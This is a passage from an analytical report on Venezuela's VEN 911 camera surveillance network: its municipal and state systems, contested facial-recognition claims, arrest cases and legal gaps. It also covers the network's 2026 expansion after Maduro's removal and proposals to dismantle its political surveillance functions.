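In Guaicaipuro, the municipality that includes the city of Los Teques, pro-government mayor Farith Fraija built a local camera system that is openly part of VEN 911. It began in 2022 with twenty cameras, connected to a VEN 911 control room under the name SOS Guaicaipuro. In December 2025, Fraija announced that there were 400, covering the roads into the city, busy avenues, squares, housing estates and poor neighborhoods. That October, he had said that installation began a year and a half earlier, so most of the cameras probably went up after early 2024.

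All of the cameras come from Hikvision. That October, Fraija posted a video from the operations room that showed the menus of a Hikvision recorder on the screens. He highlighted the recorder's ability to recognize faces and license plates, count people and map where crowds gather. An image from the control room shows the license-plate function, which is fairly direct evidence that the system reads plates. The only evidence for facial recognition is Fraija's statement and a menu, and neither shows whose photographs, if anyone's, the operators have loaded into the system.

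Cabello visited in November 2025 and praised the system because "everything can be detected". He said it allowed security forces to identify people who wanted to act with impunity. Azpúrua and Puyosa read this as an open admission of political control, but that reading is too strong, because a police chief in almost any country might say the same about robbers. The remark does show that Cabello, as national interior minister, considered a municipal system useful to his own forces.

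Chacao is a commercially important municipality in Caracas whose mayor, Gustavo Duque, belongs to a party outside the ruling coalition. Chacao has at least 310 working cameras in about five square miles. Duque calls the camera system the most modern in the country and says it recognizes faces and license plates. He has posted footage that shows clear details from more than a hundred meters away.

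Chacao's control center works with the municipal police and has a protocol for detecting "anomalous events", which include demonstrations. When operators see one, they can monitor it specifically and coordinate the deployment of officers in real time. Staff therefore treat a protest as an incident from the moment they notice it, although a city may need such a protocol to divert traffic or protect marchers.

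Azpúrua and Puyosa found signs that Chacao, an opposition-run municipality, coordinates operations with VEN 911, but no evidence that the two systems are technically integrated. They say the central government can still request and obtain access. According to the anonymous official, who is also the source for the number of cameras and the protocol, the center has switched off cameras at particular places before raids by agencies such as DGCIM so that its system would not record them. If this account is right, the switch-offs are the clearest way Chacao has helped the security forces.

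The EU's asylum agency repeats the figure of 310, but its version is less reliable than the original. It attributes the number to the mayor and gives Chacao a population density of three people per square kilometer, whereas Azpúrua and Puyosa's figure of 12,000 per square mile equals more than 4,600 per square kilometer.

The western state of Trujillo has far fewer cameras but combines them with reports from citizens. In April 2025, the governor and the health minister opened a state command center with a monitoring room for the city of Valera, which has 72 Dahua cameras. The center also works with the government program 1x10 Good Governance, which receives citizens' reports through Line 58, a feature of VenApp. Control rooms in each commune, a small unit of local government, follow up on the reports. Azpúrua and Puyosa say that the state placed its cameras mainly around government buildings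 and ruling-party offices, though they don't publish a map.

An operator in Trujillo could in principle read a report about a neighbor and then check the nearest camera. This is worrying because the government had used VenApp the previous year to collect reports about protesters. But the program also handles routine complaints about public services, and the study gives no example of an operator using a camera to follow up a political report. So far, Trujillo is evidence that the state has combined the two systems, and it is reasonable to fear that they could be used against people reported for political reasons.

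The connection between advanced cameras and VEN 911 is therefore clearest in Guaicaipuro, while in Chacao the state would depend more on requests and cooperation. A small system, such as Trujillo's with its 72 cameras, can also be intrusive if informers tell the operators where to look.

### Three cases of arrest

In July 2022, activists painted opposition slogans near Avenida Libertador in Chacao. Security forces detained them within hours, and they faced charges of incitement to hatred and conspiracy. Most belonged to the opposition party Voluntad Popular. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that civil-society groups documented evidence suggesting that camera footage led to the arrests, but they don't name the groups, describe the evidence or cite a source. Someone watching a camera could explain the speed of the arrests, but so could a passing patrol or a phone call, so this case is weak evidence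 that the cameras were used.

The evidence of camera use is much stronger for a bomb allegation from August 2025. On August 7, Cabello announced that SEBIN had foiled an attack on a new monument at Plaza Venezuela, beside the agency's own offices. He showed security-camera images of a man leaving a bag at the site and said it contained explosives. The government identified the man as José Daniel García Ortega and released a video of him confessing. The authorities arrested thirteen people in all and named Machado and four former Colombian presidents as the masterminds.

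These images show that the interior minister could obtain footage from the area and use it in a politically charged case. They don't show what was in the bag, who sent the man or how the agents worked out his name. The cameras may have belonged to VEN 911, which has its headquarters at Plaza Venezuela, or to SEBIN's building. There is also good reason to doubt the rest of the government's account. The UN investigators learned that officers had photographed several detainees with incriminating items that, according to the investigators' sources, the detainees did not have when they were arrested. Still, looking for a man who left a suspicious bag is a legitimate use of a camera, even if the government later made up the plot around him.

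The Trujillo state government had installed 18 movable cameras at the entrances to the town of Isnotú and in its center for celebrations of the canonization of José Gregorio Hernández, who was born there. On October 18, 2025, SEBIN officers detained Yorbin García, a journalist and former opposition councilman, near the town's shrine. Human-rights activists were using the occasion to call for the release of political prisoners. Researchers from Conexión Segura y Libre could not confirm that the cameras contributed to the arrest. Large numbers of SEBIN and DGCIM agents were patrolling the town, and one of them could easily have recognized a local politician.

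### Is facial recognition in use?

Puyosa has described the evidence in two different ways. She told Canadian members of parliament that facial recognition is "certainly being used" to identify and track people of interest to the government, according to openparliament.ca, a website that publishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings. According to the 2026 study, comprehensive use is uncertain, and operators are less likely to be able to identify any passer-by in real time from state databases.

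The two statements could both be true if police use the software in a few places but not nationally. Public evidence only partly supports even that limited use. Two mayors say their systems recognize faces, and Hikvision sells facial recognition software, so at least some operators probably have it. But neither mayor has shown it identifying a suspect, and none of the arrest cases above includes a documented match. The EUAA describes camera surveillance as supported by advanced facial recognition, but it relies heavily on the same study and leaves out the doubts raised in it.

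Police can identify protesters without such software. An officer can freeze a recording, print a face and show it to informers. This is slow but feasible for a few dozen people, particularly in a neighborhood where many residents know each other.

### Access, retention and the government's case

Venezuelan law is stricter about hidden microphones than about street cameras. To record conversations with a listening device, prosecutors need a judge's approval, which must state the suspected crime, the equipment and the place, and lasts at most thirty days. Police often ignore these requirements, according to Azpúrua and Puyosa, but a defense lawyer can cite them. No comparable law governs camera footage. National security forces can demand feeds from the opposition-run municipalities of Baruta and El Hatillo without a judge's approval, and Access Now notes that Venezuela has no data-protection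 law either.

There is no published rule on retention, so people can't know how long a recording might be used against them. Officials told the researchers that they keep footage for ninety days to six months. If that is true, recordings of the first protests lasted until between late October 2024 and late January 2025. Azpúrua and Puyosa suspect that VEN 911 keeps footage of people who interest the intelligence services for longer.

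Activists in Caracas told the researchers that from 2024 people spent less time in public places and stopped organizing open events. They met in small groups, changed locations often and used their phones as little as possible. Some people called the network "the party's cameras". The researchers relied partly on informal polls, so the answers don't measure how common such fears are among Venezuelans. The effect of the cameras is also hard to separate from that of mass arrests, drones and informers. But a camera can frighten people even if no one is watching its feed, and Cabello's warning probably added to that fear.

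The government describes the network as a public-safety service. Guaicaipuro's municipal government said in 2022 that its cameras had helped break up criminal gangs, and officials in Mérida said their new equipment was meant to protect the community. At VEN 911's thirteenth anniversary in November 2026, the authorities reported that it had handled more than three million calls and 140,000 incidents (Aray, 2026, *Ven 911 alcanza más de cuatro mil 200 cámaras instaladas*). That is about one incident for every 21 calls, compared with roughly one emergency for every six calls in Ecuador between 2012 and 2016, though the two services may count differently. The totals suggest that VEN 911 does a good deal of emergency work, but they don't show how often cameras helped.

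Cabello's complaint about selective filming also contains a fair argument for cameras, since a complete recording could show whether protesters or police started a clash. But the recording would help innocent protesters only if they could get it, and the UN investigators found that the authorities denied defendants access even to their own court files.

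## The network in 2026, after Maduro's removal

On January 3, 2026, US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro at Fuerte Tiuna, an army base in Caracas, and took him to the United States to face charges. Within hours his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Donald Trump declined to back the opposition leaders, María Corina Machado and Edmundo González, and instead dealt with the officials already in power. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described a three-stage plan: stabilization, economic recovery and eventually a democratic transition.

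The people running VEN 911 kept their posts. Diosdado Cabello was still interior minister in September, when he met the security agencies to discuss public order under Rodríguez's guidelines, according to González's *Ministro Diosdado Cabello sostuvo encuentro con organismos de seguridad para evaluar estrategias* (2026). General Neptalí Rodríguez, who commanded VEN 911 in June 2025, was still its director in November 2026.

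### The camera at Zone 7

In January, relatives of political prisoners camped for weeks outside Zone 7, a national police command and detention center in the Caracas municipality of Sucre, to demand the releases that the government had promised. On January 21, officers placed a camera on a tripod on the roof of a riot-control vehicle and connected it to the control panel of another camera on a nearby pole. They pointed it at the tents where the relatives slept and at the area they used as a toilet. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe the scene from videos shared on social media. The officers said the camera was legal because the camp was in a security zone near the police headquarters.

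The need to watch the entrance to their own building hardly explains why police filmed tents and a toilet. The camera could also record anyone who brought the families food, medicine or blankets. It is better evidence of political use than the earlier arrests, because the videos show officers setting it up and where they aimed it. It is still unclear who watched the footage or whether it reached a VEN 911 command center.

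Other kinds of surveillance continued. Puyosa and Azpúrua write that self-censorship peaked in January, when police searched more phones in the street and monitored social media more closely. Some travelers reported that airport migration officers had looked up their names on Google or Instagram. Despite the surveillance, on February 12 students held the largest demonstrations since the crackdown of August 2024. By March 2, a Venezuelan human-rights organization had counted 603 released political prisoners and at least 759 still in detention.

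### The end of CESPPA

The main institutional change came on February 9, when Rodríguez dissolved the Strategic Center for Security and Protection of the Homeland (CESPPA) by Decree 5.248. Maduro's government had created CESPPA in October 2013 to coordinate intelligence. By law, it could collect information from SEBIN, DGCIM and the police, and classify whatever it considered sensitive. It also linked Cuban and Iranian intelligence to the Venezuelan agencies.

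In March, Azpúrua and Puyosa called this the most significant reform of Venezuelan intelligence in over a decade. They attributed it partly to American pressure and to the withdrawal of Cuba and Iran. Nearly two thousand Cuban personnel had reportedly left Venezuela by the end of January. In July, however, they wrote in a fact sheet for the US Congress that the government had transferred CESPPA's functions to the Presidential Office and that otherwise "very little has changed in the surveillance system".

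The July assessment is more convincing because another office can coordinate intelligence just as well, and SEBIN and DGCIM, which gather much of it, still exist. Nobody has shown how much VEN 911 footage passed through CESPPA, so closing CESPPA may not have affected the cameras.

### New cameras and cables

The government kept extending the network. In July, the state company Cantv laid 5,600 meters of fiber-optic cable in Puerto Ayacucho, the capital of the southern state of Amazonas. The work created 20 connection points for VEN 911's video surveillance in eight neighborhoods, according to CiudadCCS's *Fibra óptica fortalece el sistema VEN 911 en Puerto Ayacucho* (2026).

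In August, the government of the western state of Zulia switched on 48 cameras in Maracaibo, 36 fixed and 12 able to turn, under an agreement with VEN 911. The cameras send pictures directly to VEN 911, and officials said they would use them to supervise traffic, protect roadworks and coordinate responses with the police. Zulia's network now has 178 working cameras, including some on the bridge over Lake Maracaibo, according to Andrade's *Activan 48 cámaras de televigilancia en zonas estratégicas en municipios del Zulia* (2026). The article doesn't name the manufacturer, so it doesn't show whether Venezuela has changed suppliers.

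Other projects have a less certain connection to VEN 911. Alfonzo's *En el campamento transitorio U.E.N Narciso Gonell instalan sistema automatizado de seguridad* (2026) reports that in July officials began technical inspections for an automated security system at a transitional camp in a school in Catia La Mar, on the coast near Caracas. The Caracas cameras that monitor when residents put out their garbage belong to a project of the Fundación para la Caracas Inteligente, the mayor's technology foundation. CiudadCCS reports that officials will fine people who break the rules, but doesn't mention VEN 911. The foundation previously connected other cameras to the national service, so it could presumably connect these too.

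### How many cameras does VEN 911 have?

Officials have given three national camera figures since mid-2025. In June 2025, General Rodríguez reported 3,920 working cameras, which operators watched from 26 command centers: one national, nineteen state and six municipal. On December 3, Cabello put the figure at about 7,000 on his television show, according to Azpúrua and Puyosa. In November 2026, VEN 911 reported just over 4,200 working cameras. It said it had installed 187 more at 67 locations and repaired 121 over the previous year, according to Aray.

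The first and last figures fit together well, since adding the 187 new cameras and the 121 repaired ones to 3,920 gives 4,228. The comparison is a little rough, because the additions leave out June to November 2025 and VEN 911 didn't report how many cameras broke down. But the figures suggest the network stayed at around 4,000 cameras throughout.

Cabello's figure of 7,000 working cameras doesn't fit the later count of 4,200. Subtracting the year's 308 new and repaired cameras from 4,200 leaves about 3,900 in late November 2025, only days before he spoke. If his figure was right, VEN 911 must have lost about 3,100 cameras over the next year, or more than four in ten. Venezuela's power cuts make such a loss possible, but the service would be unlikely to celebrate passing 4,200 after it.

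Azpúrua and Puyosa treat the 7,000 as a continuation of the June count and calculate an increase of 78.6% in six months, which is too precise for a comparison with a round number. They also paraphrase Cabello instead of quoting him, so it is unclear whether he included municipal or private cameras. The EUAA attributes a figure of more than 7,000 to the interior ministry, but its only source is the same study.

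Cabello most likely counted cameras that VEN 911 can get pictures from but does not operate. He had already claimed links to private cameras in April, and municipalities such as Chacao run their own. This is a guess, and he may instead have included broken or planned cameras, or exaggerated. If the guess is right, both numbers could be accurate, and the state would have access to considerably more cameras than VEN 911 counts.

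The November total is about 14% of the 30,000 cameras promised in 2013. At 187 new cameras a year, Venezuela would need almost 140 years to install the rest. The official announcements of 2025 made national growth look faster than it was. Some municipalities expanded their systems quickly, but VEN 911's count rose by only about 7% between June 2025 and November 2026. Almost two fifths of the cameras it gained in the last year were repaired ones, so maintenance is a large part of the work, as in Ecuador.

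### Emergency work and the June earthquakes

The same November report is the best recent source on VEN 911's emergency work. It lists three million calls and 140,000 incidents, or roughly 8,200 calls and 380 incidents a day if those totals cover one year, as the camera figures do. VEN 911 crews also carried out more than 36,600 patient transfers and treatments outside hospitals. According to Aray, the service has more than 4,900 employees at 28 sites, including 250 new operators, and received over 100 vehicles.

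VEN 911 therefore employs more people than it has cameras. The report doesn't include response times or the number of employees who answer phones, drive ambulances or watch screens. Still, with this many patients and staff, the emergency service is clearly more than a cover for surveillance. The figures come from the government, and the article carries state television's byline.

Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on June 24. VEN 911 says it was on the front line of the response, but the November report gives no separate figures for earthquake calls or rescues. Puyosa and Azpúrua write that the state's response was minimal during the first 48 hours. Their criticism covers the whole government, so it doesn't show how well VEN 911's crews performed.

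The earthquakes also damaged the fiber-optic backbone along the coast and knocked out mobile base stations, leaving the affected areas without mobile or internet coverage. People there would have struggled to call 911, and cameras that depended on the same cables probably stopped transmitting. According to Puyosa and Azpúrua, the telecommunications regulator took hours to authorize satellite connections and the rerouting of traffic through Colombia. Civil-society groups, including Conexión Segura y Libre, set up Starlink satellite internet for rescue teams and communities. Azpúrua directs Conexión Segura y Libre, so he has an interest in how its response compares with the regulator's. In the next earthquake, backup satellite links at the command centers would probably help more than another 187 cameras.

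During those first 48 hours, the government also used VenApp and the Patria System to collect more information about the population. Officials need to know who is missing, hurt or homeless after a disaster, but the same government had used VenApp in 2024 to collect reports about its opponents, and people who need help can't easily refuse to give their details. A rule that limited the use of the data to relief work and set a date for deleting it would have made the collection much easier to defend.

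### Washington, Caracas and Beijing

After Maduro's capture, the Trump administration demanded that Venezuela cut its ties with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. In July, Puyosa and Azpúrua described the demand more mildly, writing that Washington wanted Rodríguez to wind down the Chinese and Iranian presence. The pressure worked quickly in some areas. The Cubans left, and the United States replaced Russia as the supplier of the diluents Venezuela needs to process its heavy crude oil.

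Azpúrua and Puyosa argue that expelling Chinese technology firms would seriously disrupt the surveillance system. This is plausible for the command centers that CEIEC designed, given Ecuador's trouble updating ECU 911 without the company. It is less convincing for the Hikvision and Dahua cameras, which keep recording whether or not the manufacturers have staff in the country, and which a city can replace one at a time with another brand.

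Rodríguez has shown little sign of breaking with Beijing. On October 31, a Chinese ship delivered 1,800 prefabricated homes and 87 heavy machines for reconstruction after the earthquakes. She thanked Xi Jinping and said the aid showed the two countries' cooperation, according to the ruling party PSUV's report *Presidenta Delcy Rodríguez coordina desembarco de insumos estratégicos provenientes de China* (2026). In September, a Chinese government spokesperson insisted that other countries should not interfere with China's oil interests in Venezuela, according to Prado's *China pide que sus intereses petroleros en Venezuela queden libres de "interferencias"* (2026). These statements concern aid and oil, so they are only indirect evidence of how either government would respond to a demand to remove cameras.

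Venezuela may be looking for more Chinese technology. It has signed a memorandum with iFlytek, a Chinese artificial-intelligence company under US sanctions, according to Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026). The article describes a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which warns that the direction is clear but says the surveillance capability does not yet exist. The interior ministry's inconclusive talks with Synesis are a good reason not to assume that the memorandum will produce it.

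In October, the US Treasury removed Venezuela from its list of countries of concern under rules that restrict certain American technology investments, according to De La Cruz's *U.S. removes Venezuela from list of countries of concern for technology investments* (2026). The removal is separate from the 2020 sanctions on CEIEC.

### Sanctions relief and what to dismantle

Puyosa and Azpúrua want Congress to make sanctions relief and economic aid depend on the "verified dismantling of the surveillance apparatus". They also want regular State Department reports on progress. They made these requests in a fact sheet for a July 15 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. Three organizations endorsed the fact sheet, including the Washington Office on Latin America.

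The fact sheet also argues on economic grounds that investors' property is no safer than dissidents' messages, because prosecutors can obtain telecommunications and financial records without a court order. It notes that visiting American officials and investors usually stay in Chacao, within view of municipal cameras that national security forces can access. It lists the lack of data protection among the obstacles to economic recovery that remained in July.

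The fact sheet combines two aims, reducing China's role and shutting out the intelligence agencies, and Venezuela could achieve one without the other. If it replaced every Hikvision camera with an American one, SEBIN could watch the new pictures just as easily. Venezuela could also keep its Chinese cameras and cut off the agencies' access, which would matter far more to protesters. Washington may care more about reducing China's role, since Trump has put American economic and strategic interests ahead of democracy in Venezuela.

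The proposal also needs to describe more exactly what VEN 911 does. The fact sheet says the system has "AI-enhanced facial recognition" but omits the doubts in the March study. Inspectors can't confirm that Venezuela has removed a feature unless they first establish where it exists.

There is a strong case for keeping the emergency service, because closing the command centers would take away a number that people call thousands of times a day, along with its ambulances and dispatchers. In their March recommendations, Azpúrua and Puyosa call for dismantling "political surveillance infrastructure", which would not rule out a phone line and some traffic cameras. Dispatchers could still use live video for accidents and fires while the government removed SEBIN's and DGCIM's direct access, stored footage only briefly and logged every viewing. Investigators could ask a judge for access to older footage,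 as the law already requires for listening devices.

Venezuelan judges answer to the government in practice, so requiring their approval might become a formality. This is the best argument for also removing cameras from places where people gather to protest, or switching off the software that searches for faces. It also makes outside inspection important. Anyone can see from the street that a camera is gone, but inspectors need access to the servers and their logs to check who can use the system. Even then, an administrator could delete SEBIN's account before an inspection and restore it afterwards, so a single visit would prove little.
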